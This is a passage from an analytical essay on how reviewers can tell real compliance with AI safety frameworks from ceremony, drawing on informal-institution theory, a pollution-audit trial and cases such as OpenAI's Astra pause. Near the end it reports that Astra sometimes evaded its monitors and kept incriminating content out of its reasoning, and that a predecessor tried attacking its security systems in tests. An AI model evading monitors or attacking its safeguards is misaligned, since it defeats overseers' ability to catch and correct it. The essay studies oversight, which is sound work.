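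The overall rate can rise even when compliance gets worse for every kind of decision. Suppose that in the next quarter staff make 840 security exceptions and 300 safeguard changes, the reverse of before, and follow the rules for 50 of the 60 expansions, 90% of the exceptions and 76% of the safeguard changes, all lower rates than before. The overall rate would still rise from 81.9% to 86.2%, because more of the decisions would be security exceptions, for which staff usually follow the rules. A company could produce the same effect on purpose by splitting one exception into ten routine ones, so anyone comparing two quarters should compare the rate for each kind of decision and check whether the number of occasions has changed.

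## Finding the informal rules that engineers follow

In the invented example, 22 of 100 safeguard changes went live before their tests had finished. Counting these changes is only half of O'Donnell's double task. The reviewer still has to find out whether the engineers were following a rule on those 22 occasions and, if so, what it was.

The political scientists Gretchen Helmke and Steven Levitsky took up this part of O'Donnell's argument in *Informal Institutions and Comparative Politics* (2003), which defines informal institutions as shared rules, usually unwritten, that people create, pass on and enforce outside official channels. They borrow an example to distinguish these rules from habits. People regularly take off their coats in a restaurant because they are warm, and nobody minds if someone keeps a coat on. Men also regularly take off their hats in church, but this is an informal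 rule because a man who keeps his on can expect disapproval. The sanction for breaking an informal rule can be as mild as gossip or a hostile remark.

The same behaviour can be a rule in one place and a habit in another. Helmke and Levitsky count bribery as an institution where superiors organise it or everyone expects it of an official. Where officials take bribes because they are badly paid and unlikely to be caught, each may just be responding to the same incentives. There may also be no stable pattern. Helmke and Levitsky describe presidents who abused their powers because nothing restrained them, which shows that the written rules were weak but not that an unwritten rule had replaced them.

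The 22 late tests could reflect an informal rule, a shared inconvenience such as a slow test system, or disorder. A company could fix a slow system by buying more computers, but that would not change a rule that managers enforce.

### Four kinds of informal rule

Helmke and Levitsky sort informal rules by whether people expect the written rule to be enforced and whether they want the result it would produce. This gives four types, which the last two columns below apply to a safety policy.

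| Type | Is the written rule enforced? | Do people want its result? | Usual effect on the compliance rate | Likely effect on safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complementary | Yes | Yes | None | Helps |
| Accommodating | Yes | No | None | Weakens protection |
| Substitutive | No | Yes | Lowers it | May protect |
| Competing | No | No | Lowers it | Defeats protection |

A complementary rule fills a gap in the written policy. Suppose a policy requires a test before every safeguard change but has no rule for when two changes need the same test machine. If all the engineers know that the change affecting more users goes first, the policy works better. The United States Senate relies on unwritten customs of this kind, such as courtesy and specialisation.

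An accommodating informal rule lets people follow the letter of a formal rule while violating its spirit. If a policy requires tests before more than 100 colleagues can use a new model version, managers might keep each version at 99 users and remove one person whenever they add another. Several hundred people might then use the untested version within a month without anyone breaking the policy. Helmke and Levitsky find this type among people who dislike a formal rule's effects but can't change it or openly break it.

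Substitutive rules appear when a formal body has stopped doing its job. When the Peruvian army and other state agencies abandoned parts of the highlands during an insurgency, peasants organised their own patrols. Similarly, a developer's policy might require approval from a review board that no longer meets, so engineers might ask two experienced colleagues to spend an afternoon trying to defeat each changed safeguard.

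When an informal rule competes with a written one, people can't follow both. Helmke and Levitsky cite a study of Ghana in which most civil servants believed they would lose standing in their community if they followed official procedure instead of finding jobs for relatives. An engineer is in a similar position if the policy requires a test but everyone on the team knows that nobody delays a launch to run one.

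A compliance rate counts the check by two experienced colleagues and the launch team's shortcut as the same kind of breach, although the colleagues' check is an attempt to keep the safeguard working. It also counts the managers with 99 users as fully compliant. The type therefore has to appear beside the rate. A reviewer should also test any claim that a substitute protects people, because engineers who dislike slow tests have a reason to describe their shortcut as an equally good check.

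Helmke and Levitsky note that one practice can belong to more than one type, and that an accommodating rule may help a written rule survive by reducing demands to change it. Managers who are satisfied with 99 users may be less inclined to campaign against testing. A substitute can also give people an interest in keeping the official body weak. The two experienced colleagues might develop such an interest if they came to enjoy their influence.

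The type of informal rule also affects the remedy. A developer could end the 99-user practice by rewriting the rule to count everyone who has ever had access. It could make the substitute unnecessary by getting the review board to meet again. Mexican opposition leaders similarly relied less on private deals over disputed elections once the electoral courts became credible. Stricter enforcement may end a competing rule, or the organisation may write that rule into its formal policy. Argentina did the latter in 1994, when it added emergency decrees to its constitution after President Carlos Menem had used them extensively without constitutional authority. If a developer did the same with its launch shortcut, its compliance rate would rise, but it would lose the protection that the original rule provided.

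Informal rules that arose in response to a written rule tend to change when that rule changes, while those with other origins are harder to change. For example, the pressure to keep launch dates is older than any safety framework, so rewriting the framework probably wouldn't remove it.

### From a list of breaches to a candidate rule

Helmke and Levitsky warn against two shortcuts. One is to find two places with similar written rules but different results and attribute the difference to informal rules, which makes "informal rule" a name for anything unexplained. The other is to treat every stable departure from the written rules as an informal rule, which would include habits such as taking off one's coat in a restaurant. Helmke and Levitsky set out what a better study must establish but don't give a step-by-step procedure. The procedure below adapts their work to an AI developer, and nobody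 seems to have tried it.

The reviewer begins by grouping the breaches, and needs the compliant changes for comparison.

| Group of safeguard changes | Changes | Breaches | Breach rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made by the filter team | 58 | 13 | 22% |
| Made by other teams | 42 | 9 | 21% |
| Requested by a director | 20 | 6 | 30% |
| Requested by anyone else | 80 | 16 | 20% |
| Last three days before a launch | 30 | 16 | 53% |
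| Any other time | 70 | 6 | 9% |

The filter team made most of the late changes, but only because it made most of the changes overall. Directors' requests have a somewhat higher breach rate, though with 20 cases the difference could easily be chance. The launch date matters much more. The reviewer finds that 18 of the 30 changes just before a launch only adjusted a setting, such as how suspicious a request must look before a filter blocks it. Fifteen of those 18 went live before their tests finished, compared with only one of the 12 that altered code.

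The reviewer can now write down a candidate rule: in the last three days before a launch, changes to settings go live before engineers test them. This rule accounts for 15 of the 22 breaches. The other seven may have separate causes, and the reviewer shouldn't stretch the rule to include them.

Anyone who tries enough groupings will find a striking pattern by chance, so the reviewer needs to test the candidate rule on new cases. Nobody has examined the other 740 safeguard changes from the same quarter, all made before anyone proposed the rule. The reviewer records a prediction, then draws 20 settings changes from the days before launches and 20 from all the other changes. If the pattern is real, about 17 of the first 20 and two of the other 20 should have late tests. If it was an accident, each group should have four or five.

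The reviewer should also include some cases where rival explanations lead to different predictions. If directors' requests were the real reason engineers skip tests, engineers should also tend to skip the test for a settings change that a director requested long before a launch.

### Asking what would happen to someone who waited

A successful prediction shows that engineers behave in a regular way, but the pattern could still be a habit and not an informal rule. Helmke and Levitsky want the investigator to identify what people expect of one another, which community shares the expectation, and how its members communicate and enforce it. The reviewer has to talk to the engineers to learn this.

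The most useful question to ask engineers is what would happen to a colleague who, the day before a launch, followed the written rule and delayed a settings change until its test finished.

| Typical answer | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| "Nothing, but the test queue is hopeless that week" | A common response to an obstacle |
| "The launch manager would complain, and people would stop giving her urgent work" | An informal rule |
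| "The director told us all in March that settings are exempt" | An instruction that outsiders can't see, closer to a formal rule |
| Everyone answers differently | No shared rule |

The exemption announced in March is a borderline case between a formal and an informal rule. Helmke and Levitsky define formal rules as openly codified and communicated through channels widely accepted as official. A director's message to the whole team may meet part of that definition even though it contradicts the published policy.

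In the first sample, engineers waited for the tests on three of the 18 settings changes made just before a launch. Those engineers are probably the best people to interview, because they can describe what happened to them instead of guessing. If nobody complained about the wait, the case for the candidate rule looks weaker. The reviewer should also ask how new colleagues learn about the practice and whether other teams follow it, since the launch team may follow a rule that the infrastructure team doesn't know about.

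It is better to ask engineers what they expect to happen than what they believe in. An engineer may think testing is very important and still know that she would be criticised for waiting for it. Helmke and Levitsky suggest that asking Latin American judges whether they expect to stay on the bench comes closer to finding an informal institution than asking experts whether a court is legitimate. An anonymous survey could similarly ask engineers how likely a manager is to object to a delay.

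Some developers already accept interviews as evidence. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes NVIDIA's framework, which describes interviews with engineering teams as a way to learn about "internal safety practices". But engineers may give fewer awkward answers to their own company's interviewer than to an outsider.

This work is slow. Helmke and Levitsky observe that nearly all research on informal institutions consists of abstract theory or single case studies, and they think there is probably no substitute for intensive fieldwork. They advise starting with the formal rules and looking further where those rules explain results poorly. In the invented example, that means starting with safeguard changes rather than security exceptions, where compliance was 92%. At a developer, however, this approach can miss accommodating rules like the 99-user limit, because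 they don't change the compliance rate.

### What interviews at technology companies have found

The launch rule in the example is invented, but people in technology companies have described similar pressures. For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) interviewed 25 people, most of whom worked or had worked on responsible AI at technology companies. They contacted more than 150 people, many of whom declined because of confidentiality agreements or legal advice. They also spent about 40 hours in 2022 observing talks, conferences and webinars, which showed them how people in the field speak in public but not how they make decisions at work.

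Ethics staff said colleagues were mostly friendly but put launch dates first. One former engineer said sometimes no vice-president would support the team "getting in the way of somebody's product launch". Another interviewee said that "putting more brakes on it was a risky thing to do". This second remark is the closest to evidence of an informal rule, because it describes a personal risk in slowing things down. Ali and colleagues also found that companies rewarded measurable growth, while the benefits of ethics work were hard to measure. Frequent reorganisations broke up the relationships the staff depended on. One intern had three bosses in three months, and a team that changes so quickly may not keep any unwritten rule for long.

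These interviews predate the first safety framework, and many companies have since made their reviews more formal. *Minimum Viable Ethics* (Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer, 2024) found some of this change in interviews with 26 people at eight companies between February and July 2023. Several companies had release procedures with required documents, checkpoints and named approvers. Ethics staff could insist on essential changes before a release and leave slower ones for later versions.

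Formal reviews gave reviewers little authority. One scientist recalled being told, before a major launch, that the team had three months and that "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think". The company had well-defined guidelines and release procedures. Concerns were more likely to be heeded when staff could present them as matters of regulation or product quality. Several interviewees seemed to accept that they should supply information and leave the decision to the product team, and one called this the right arrangement.

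That arrangement may not have been an informal rule, because product managers may have had formal authority to decide. If the written procedure required only that they receive advice, a manager who ignored the advice broke no rule, and the weakness would be in the policy. Ahlawat and colleagues add that many interviewees knew little about how product teams reached their final decisions, so a reviewer would also need to hear from those teams.

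*Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (Smith, Luka and colleagues, 2026) interviewed 25 product managers and surveyed 303 people, about half of whom were product managers. One manager said "promotions and rewards are very tied to shipping stuff". Another assumed that a tool was acceptable because other teams must have approved it. Neither remark is enough to identify an informal rule. Managers who chase promotions may each be responding to the same incentive, like badly paid officials who take bribes, and a manager who assumes that someone else has checked may not know that a rule is being broken. If the promotion criteria are in writing, the conflict may be between two formal rules.

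In the survey, 77% of respondents named a lack of clarity about what responsibility looks like as a challenge, and 37% named a lack of incentives. Only 14% had taken part in adversarial testing, or deliberately trying to make a system fail. Such testing was much more common where respondents reported a company policy on generative AI, with an odds ratio of 14.4. An odds ratio compares odds rather than rates, so if 5% of people without a policy did such testing, the ratio would imply about 43% of people with one did, or roughly nine times the rate. The survey can't show that a policy causes testing, because the same people reported both and companies that write policies may differ in other ways. It does give some reason to think that written policies may matter.

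All three studies focus more on ethics programmes, which deal with matters such as fairness and privacy, than on frameworks for catastrophic risks. Many of the people surveyed worked outside the technology industry, and some only used AI tools in their jobs. Safety staff at a leading AI developer may have more authority, and their frameworks sometimes set definite conditions for a release. The studies are most useful as a source of informal rules to test, such as "advice is welcome if it doesn't move the date".

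### What staff at AI developers have described

Staff at the leading developers have given more direct accounts, though seldom about routine decisions. The most specific account concerns a safety review at OpenAI. The company's former chief technology officer, Mira Murati, gave it in a video deposition shown in May 2026 during Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. According to *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026), she said the chief executive, Sam Altman, had told her that the legal team had cleared a new model to bypass an internal safety board. Asked whether Altman was telling the truth, she answered "no".

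A summary by AI Directory adds that Murati checked with the company's top lawyer, found that his account didn't match Altman's, and made sure the model went to the board anyway, so it would be wrong to cite this as a skipped review. Piedmont Exedra reported that Musk's lawyer contended Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review. The two accounts conflict if they refer to the same model. The jury rejected Musk's suit (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*), but the case was about OpenAI's move away from its original mission, so the verdict doesn't settle what happened to the model.

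If Murati's account is accurate, it is good evidence about one occasion, because she was under oath and took part in the events. It also suggests that the written procedure had some force, since bypassing it seemed to require a legal excuse and a senior manager insisted on following it. To establish an informal rule, a reviewer would also need to know whether other managers had heard similar claims and what they expected to happen if they sent a model to the board regardless. Natasha McCauley, a former board member, testified that the board was hearing of a "toxic culture" in which others copied dishonest behaviour. This is closer to a description of a shared pattern, but she was repeating other people's reports.

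Other accounts are broader. Rosie Campbell, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, testified that the company became more focused on commercial products and dissolved her team at the end of 2024. *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) reported in February that safety researchers had publicly left OpenAI and Anthropic with warnings about the risks. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe to release* (Mills, 2026), published in November, drew on more than two dozen sources. These accounts are evidence that some people with inside knowledge are seriously concerned. But staff can follow every rule and still think a model is dangerous, so their fears are better evidence of whether the policies are adequate than of whether people follow them. People who resign, testify or contact a journalist are also unlikely to be typical of their colleagues.

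Anthropic's explanation for rewriting its policy in February 2026 is one of the more useful leads. According to GovAI, the company argued that the old version had discouraged it from declaring that a model had reached a higher capability threshold, because doing so would trigger very costly safeguards or even a pause. This doesn't show that anyone acted on the incentive, but a reviewer could still derive a candidate rule from it, "don't declare a threshold reached if the evidence leaves room for doubt", and check whether staff demanded stronger evidence for declarations that would trigger such measures than for those that wouldn't.

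Favourable accounts need the same caution. KnowTechie reported that Calvin French-Owen, an engineer who left OpenAI in 2025, wrote that the company takes practical risks seriously, including political manipulation and biological weapons. He may well be right, but a company can take a risk seriously and still fail to run a required test on time.

He also reports that OpenAI grew from 1,000 to 3,000 people during his time there, and that after little more than a year he had been there longer than about 70% of the staff (Willison, 2025). People can follow an unwritten rule only once they have learned it, so a reviewer could compare breaches by length of service. Engineers who start skipping tests after their first few months may be learning the rule from colleagues. If most breaches come from people in their first weeks, they may not know what the written policy requires.

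## Telling compliance from ceremony

A developer could have a compliance rate of 100%, with every required test run on time and fully recorded, and still release every model on the date it had planned. If no result could have changed a release, the tests were a ceremony, but a reviewer who only counted completed tests could not tell.

O'Donnell noticed something similar in the new democracies, where officials in congress, the courts and parts of the executive performed rituals and made speeches "as if the formal rules were the main guides of behavior". He thought officials who paid tribute to the rules made it easier for citizens to demand that they really follow them. But he also thought the hypocrisy, which was often blatant, bred cynicism about the institutions and the people who ran them. As long as it was plain to see, people took particularism for granted as the way to gain and use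 power.

Both consequences are plausible at an AI company. The Midas Project could accuse OpenAI of departing from its framework only because OpenAI had published one and kept referring to it. But a scientist whose managers tell her before a launch that her findings won't matter will probably put less effort into the next review. A ceremonial rule is better than no rule in one respect, because critics can appeal to it, but it may make staff harder to convince when the company later wants a rule followed.

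In *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan explained why organisations adopt structures they hardly use. Governments, investors and the public expect a well-run organisation to have certain offices and procedures. An organisation that has them gains legitimacy and resources, whether or not they help it do its work. Where the procedures would get in the way, the organisation keeps them separate from its daily work, which Meyer and Rowan called decoupling. It also avoids close inspection, and its members rely on one another's good faith. This can happen without anyone lying, because the person who writes a safety report may sincerely believe that someone else acts on it.

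Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell's *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* (2012) distinguishes policies that people don't follow from policies that they follow to no effect. Bromley and Powell argued that outside monitoring tends to replace the first kind with the second, especially where it is hard to measure whether the work serves its purpose. If they are right, the new state laws could raise compliance rates at AI developers without making the models much safer.

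Ceremony is only one way of following a policy to no effect. A test that measures the wrong danger is inadequate, but it isn't ceremonial if it often stops releases. Ceremony also differs from following an insignificant rule, which requires only what staff would have done anyway. Staff might never have run a ceremonial test if no rule had required it.

A reviewer can look for ceremony by checking the order of events, the effect of bad results, what the developer has given up to follow the rule, how scores are distributed around a limit, how exceptions are handled, and what happens after a breach. Research on pollution audits supports the check on scores. The other checks are proposals that nobody seems to have tried on an AI developer.

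### The order of events

Logs can prove that a test finished on Tuesday and that a director signed the release on Wednesday, but the real decision may have come earlier. If the company had briefed journalists and promised the model to a large customer the week before, it had mostly decided by then. The reviewer should find out when backing out became difficult and compare that date with the date of the test. If the test could change the decision, earlier planning documents usually contain an alternative in case the model fails. Someone may have drafted the approval for a ceremonial test before the results arrived.

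A company can fake the right order by delaying the signature until after the test. An honest company can also look bad on this check, because it may announce a date but intend to miss it if the results are poor. The reviewer should therefore ask whether the company has ever missed an announced date for that reason.

### Bad results that change nothing

Suppose two companies each test 100 releases and get 40 bad results. Both comply perfectly with the rule that requires the test.

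| | Releases held after a bad result | Releases held after a good result | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company X | 18 of 40 (45%) | 3 of 60 (5%) | 40 points |
| Company Y | 4 of 40 (10%) | 5 of 60 (8%) | 2 points |

If the results did not affect the decisions, each company's holds would follow bad and good results roughly in proportion to how often each occurred. About eight of Company X's 21 holds would then have followed bad results, but 18 did. For Company Y, the expected number was about four of nine, which matches the actual four. On these figures, a bad result makes a hold nine times as likely at Company X and makes almost no difference at Company Y.

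The samples are small, so the comparison is imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the difference, calculated from Wilson intervals for the two rates, runs from about 23 to 56 points at Company X and from about −10 to 16 points at Company Y. Bad results may therefore have some influence at Company Y, but probably much less than at Company X.

Company X's pattern could appear even if nobody there read the safety results. A hastily built model may fail its safety tests but be delayed because it crashes too often. Managers who had already decided to postpone a release might also describe a borderline result as bad, because "we held it for safety" sounds better than "it wasn't ready". The reviewer can check for this by reading the reasons staff recorded at the time and comparing the date of each hold with the date of the result.

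Company Y's pattern has innocent explanations too. Its engineers may fix problems quickly enough that no hold is needed. Suppose that in 30 of the 36 cases where Company Y went ahead after a bad result, the engineers first added a safeguard and the model passed a repeat test. Bad results would then have led to changes in 34 of 40 cases, but a count of holds would include only 4 of them. The reviewer should therefore count every change that followed a result, including extra safeguards, retraining and restrictions on who could use the model. Company Y may also use a test so sensitive that it labels many harmless results as bad, or it may abandon its most dangerous models before the formal test, leaving only mild cases.

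A better comparison uses only the results close to the limit. A model that scores just over the limit is probably much like one that scores just under it, so crashes and launch pressure should affect both about equally. If a company holds back half of the releases just over the limit and hardly any of those just under it, the limit is probably the reason.

A company that expected this check could hold back a few models that no customer was waiting for, so the reviewer should see whether it also held back any of the releases that mattered most to the business.

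### Delays, exceptions and penalties

A safety rule that constrains a company should occasionally set back its commercial plans. The best evidence is a release schedule written before a bad safety result, together with the later release date and an estimate of the revenue lost between the two dates. If compliance is ceremonial, reviews always finish just in time for the planned launch. But a company can present an ordinary engineering delay as a safety delay, particularly if it never announced a date. The absence of delays is also weak evidence of ceremony, since a company that starts its safety work early may rarely need to delay a release.

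If a company granted all 50 requests to skip a safety test, most of them within an hour, the approval was probably a formality. But staff may instead have learned which requests would fail and stopped making them, which would also produce a perfect approval rate. Interviews can help distinguish the two, because engineers usually know which requests, if any, would be refused. A few refusals don't prove much either, because the company could have refused requests that nobody cared about. It is more useful to find out whether a refused team then ran the test or got permission from someone else.

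Companies usually promise some response to breaches. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) commits the company to investigate possible noncompliance and to take "appropriate and proportional corrective action" if it substantiates a report. If the company takes this commitment seriously, its records should show investigations followed by changes to software, staffing or deadlines, and the same breach should become rarer. Records of a ceremonial commitment may instead show a long series of breaches, each marked as closed after a reminder to staff. Punishment is harder to interpret. A company can fake seriousness by disciplining a junior engineer and leaving alone the manager who set the deadline, and it may be sensible to punish no one, since people hide mistakes when they expect punishment. The reviewer should therefore give more weight to whether the breach recurs than to whether anyone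 was punished.

### Results just under a limit

When many results fall just inside a limit and few fall just outside it, someone may be adjusting the results. But people may also be doing only as much work as it takes to pass, which is legitimate, or whoever set the limit may have chosen a level that most could narrowly meet. This pattern only shows up across many results, so xAI's single score of 49%, under a limit of 50%, can't show whether the company adjusted its result.

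The best evidence on how to separate these explanations comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year randomised trial run with the state's pollution regulator. Since 1996, plants with a high potential to pollute had been required to submit a yearly audit by a certified firm. The auditors visited for about a day in each of three seasons and measured air and water pollution. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

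The system had strict rules on paper. Auditors needed relevant degrees and new certification every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for false reports. A plant that submitted no audit risked closure. But plants in the trial that stayed under the old system paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, when doing the work properly at a typical textile plant cost roughly 40,000. Some auditors were evidently skipping some measurements. Plants, auditors and the regulator all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable, and the regulator's review was mostly a formality. All three knew about the practice and went along with it, which is close to what O'Donnell meant by an informal institution.

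The trial covered all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. The researchers randomly chose 233 of them for a reformed system, which had four parts:

- the researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random
- a central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees
- independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings
- in the second year, auditors whose readings came closer to the repeat readings earned more, with fees from 35,000 to 52,500 rupees

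Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at a sample of the plants under the old system, without telling the auditors that they might. The researchers could then compare what auditors reported with what someone else measured at the same place soon afterwards. The figures for airborne particles are the clearest:

| | Auditors' readings just under the limit | Repeat readings just under the limit |
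|---|---|---|
| Plants under the old system | 73% | 19% |
| Plants under the reformed system | 39% | 14% |

"Just under" means between 75% and 100% of the legal limit. Under the old system, auditors reported 7% of plants as over the limit for particles, but 59% were over it in the repeat readings. If plants had been cutting their pollution to slightly below the limit, or if the state had set a limit that suited them, the repeat readings would also have clustered just under the limit. They did not, so the auditors must have been inventing or adjusting the numbers.

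Across all the pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported 29% of readings as compliant. The reform cut such false reports by about 80%. Many audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported higher pollution at the reformed plants, so the improvement didn't come from hiring more honest firms. Duflo and colleagues could not separate the effects of the reform's four parts experimentally, but reported pollution at the reformed plants jumped when pay for accuracy began, which suggests that the pay had its own effect.

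The reform also reduced pollution. About six months after the last audit visits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the reformed plants than at the others. Most of the improvement was in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants, which had the most to fear because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for extreme violations. The share of readings within the limit rose by less than three percentage points, too small a change to distinguish from chance. Researchers who measured only compliance would have concluded that the reform had hardly affected the plants, because many of the worst polluters had improved but were still over the limit. The size of the average effect is uncertain, since it falls to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations if the researchers cap the few most extreme readings.

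A similar recheck would be easier at an AI developer in one respect, because a company can store the exact version of a model it tested, while smoke changes from day to day. Outsiders could choose a random fifth of the company's safety evaluations and repeat them on the stored versions with the same settings. A developer that invented its scores could spread them out to avoid a suspicious cluster, but it would still have trouble matching the repeat results. A recheck would not detect a company that trained a model to do well on a particular test, because the repeat score would be just as good.

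The trial also bears on who should choose the auditor. Illinois will bar developers from paying an auditor more for a favourable result, but each developer will still hire its own. Under Gujarat's old system, auditors had a similar reason to please the plants, because a reputation for leniency helped them win business. The problem may be milder for AI, since developers are much more visible than Indian textile plants and large audit firms have more to lose. Even so, certification and a ban on bonuses may not be enough to prevent it.

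### The pressure to find no danger

The Gujarat auditors gained by reporting that plants were within the limit. An AI developer's own staff may also gain by concluding that a model lacks a dangerous capability, because the opposite conclusion can require the developer to add expensive safeguards or pause.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the February 2026 rewrite of Anthropic's policy, described this incentive in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), a post that gives his own views and not the company's. Writing about the old policy's higher thresholds, which covered help with weapons and the automation of AI research, he said he felt "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities" and similar pressure to declare that safeguards were on track. He added that he didn't think Anthropic had made unreasonable calls.

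His account of the pressure is credible, since he worked on the policy full time and the admission is awkward for his employer. But the pressure was also one of his main arguments for the new policy. His view that the calls were reasonable is weaker evidence, because he had a stake in them, and people under pressure are often poor judges of how it has affected them. Gallagher reports his denial fairly but treats the pressure as a sign that self-regulation is breaking down, though pressure alone doesn't show that anyone gave in to it.

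One decision counts against the idea that Anthropic's assessments were pure ceremony. In May 2025 the company switched on stricter safeguards because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk from chemical and biological weapons was low. More than nine months later, according to Karnofsky, it still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high. So Anthropic had accepted a burden while the evidence was ambiguous. Karnofsky also believes Anthropic's models became harder to trick into helping with such weapons than they would have been without something like the policy. That improvement took work from many teams with other priorities.

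Those safeguards were difficult but achievable, whereas Karnofsky saw no plausible way to meet the higher thresholds' requirements in time without something like a pause, possibly for years. The May 2025 decision doesn't show how staff would have judged evidence if the consequence had been a pause. If assessments at those thresholds were ceremonial, earlier drafts might contain less comfortable conclusions than the final version, and the threshold's definition might become stricter as models approached it. Staff might also demand stronger evidence for a conclusion that forced a pause than for one that didn't.

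A reviewer could test for such a double standard by giving the original evidence to outside specialists without telling them how much of a burden each conclusion would have placed on the company. Suppose the specialists and the company agreed on nearly all the assessments where the burden was small, but in 20 assessments where it was large, the specialists found that a model had reached the threshold six times and the company found this only once. That would be good evidence that the pressure had affected the results, even if each of the company's decisions looked defensible separately.

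Karnofsky expects staff to find it easier to be honest in the new Risk Reports because a worrying conclusion no longer commits the company to a pause. He may be right, but without that commitment the reports also have less influence on the company's decision, so they could become both more accurate and more ceremonial. Karnofsky relies instead on embarrassment, annoyed leaders and performance reviews to keep people working towards the company's safety goals. Comparing what Anthropic does after worrying reports with what it does after reassuring ones would test whether these pressures are enough.

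### The Astra pause

Karnofsky also wrote that he didn't believe any leading AI company would unilaterally pause or significantly slow its work because of such a policy. Less than six months later, OpenAI paused some of its work on Astra, a model it was preparing for release. OpenAI described the sequence of events in its own posts.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI reported |
|---|---|
| After the Hugging Face attack in July | A two-week pause in some training, including some of Astra's |
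| 6 August | Staff conclude that they cannot rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra |
| 7 August | A pause in any Astra work that does not yet meet stricter security controls |
| 18 August | The largest planned training run is on hold and many other jobs are still paused |
| 28 August | The large training run restarts |
| 1 September | Astra is Critical, and its safeguards are sufficient for release |
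| 3 September | The company releases GPT-6 Astra |

For a Critical cyber model, the framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security standards good enough for that level. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced a pause only for activities that fell short of the new controls. This might be consistent with the rule if staff had already specified the standards, since work that met them could then continue, or if the rule applies only once OpenAI has confirmed that a model is Critical, which it announced on 1 September. But the framework also requires extra safeguards during development for models that OpenAI forecasts will become Critical. If Astra's training continued for several days in August before anyone had written the standards down, a strict tester could reasonably call that a breach.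 Comparing the dates of the internal standards with the training logs would resolve most of this.

OpenAI could have followed the rule only partly and still have taken it seriously. Several facts suggest that its compliance wasn't just ceremony. If it had been, the easiest outcome would have been to rate Astra as High, slightly below Critical, as OpenAI had rated its predecessor. Staff instead reached an inconvenient conclusion, and the company acted on it within a day, although outsiders can't tell when the first warning signs appeared.

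The pause also seems to have been expensive. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI reported "great cost and delays to frontier research" from the new security requirements. It estimated that monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing power used by the monitored work. These are OpenAI's own statements, and it did not publish the total cost.

It is harder to separate the framework's effect from the effect of the attack on Hugging Face. After the attack, OpenAI had strong reasons to secure its research systems, whatever its framework required. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the two-week training pause as a response to the attack, although the August post had linked the general slowdown to both the attack and Astra. A reviewer therefore shouldn't attribute the whole two-week pause to the framework.

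One change is easier to attribute to the framework. After the attack, OpenAI began requiring monitoring for certain training runs and evaluations in which capable models used tools. When it decided on 7 August that Astra might be Critical, it extended the requirement to every use of Astra with tools. This extension followed directly from the assessment and applied to the model assessed. If the framework had been purely ceremonial, the possible Critical rating would not have changed what the company was already doing.

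Publicity limits how far anyone can generalise from the pause. Journalists and governments were watching OpenAI closely after the attack, much as outsiders watch the elections O'Donnell described. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company had told the White House about its plans. Calling a model too dangerous for ordinary safeguards also advertises how capable it is, so the conclusion may have been less inconvenient for OpenAI than it appears.

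### The decision to release

The evidence is weaker for the September release than for the August pause. The framework allowed the release once OpenAI's leadership judged that the safeguards would "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. OpenAI had written in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model became Critical. OpenAI was still rewriting the framework on 18 August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It was therefore applying the rule while deciding what should replace it.

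OpenAI did publish reasons for its confidence. It reported that Astra refused 91.5% of disallowed requests in tests of attempts to bypass the model's cyber safeguards, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. It also built tests in which a model could attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing its assigned task. Sol attempted this in 56% of the tests and Astra in none. The company initially limited Astra's most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers.

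OpenAI also published the unfavorable finding that Astra could sometimes evade its monitors. Astra had more control over its written reasoning than Sol did and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. OpenAI relied on those monitors as a second layer of protection, yet it released the model. It explained that the failures came mostly from tests in which people had told the model to evade the monitors, and that Astra broke safety restrictions less often than Sol overall.

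That may have been a sound judgement, but a reviewer would expect to see the same judgement if no result could have stopped the release, since a company can nearly always give reasons why a bad result is acceptable. Publishing the result counts somewhat in OpenAI's favour, though disclosing a bad result is much easier for a company than delaying a release. OpenAI published two posts in the week of the release, and neither includes a score that would have prevented it. If staff had written down such a score in August and Astra had then passed, it would be much easier to believe that the tests could have stopped the release.

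The company's conduct under its Preparedness Framework also doesn't show whether it follows its legal framework. Forlini reported that the legal framework's risk tiers were missing from the same release.

The most useful missing document is probably the release schedule as it stood on 5 August, the day before staff concluded that Astra might be Critical. OpenAI wrote that it had "delayed parts of Astra's development and release", but it had never announced a release date. If Astra was scheduled to launch in mid-August, the assessment and the work that followed cost OpenAI roughly three weeks of sales in a very competitive market. If the launch was already scheduled for the first week of September, the safeguards may still have been real, but the release was not delayed.
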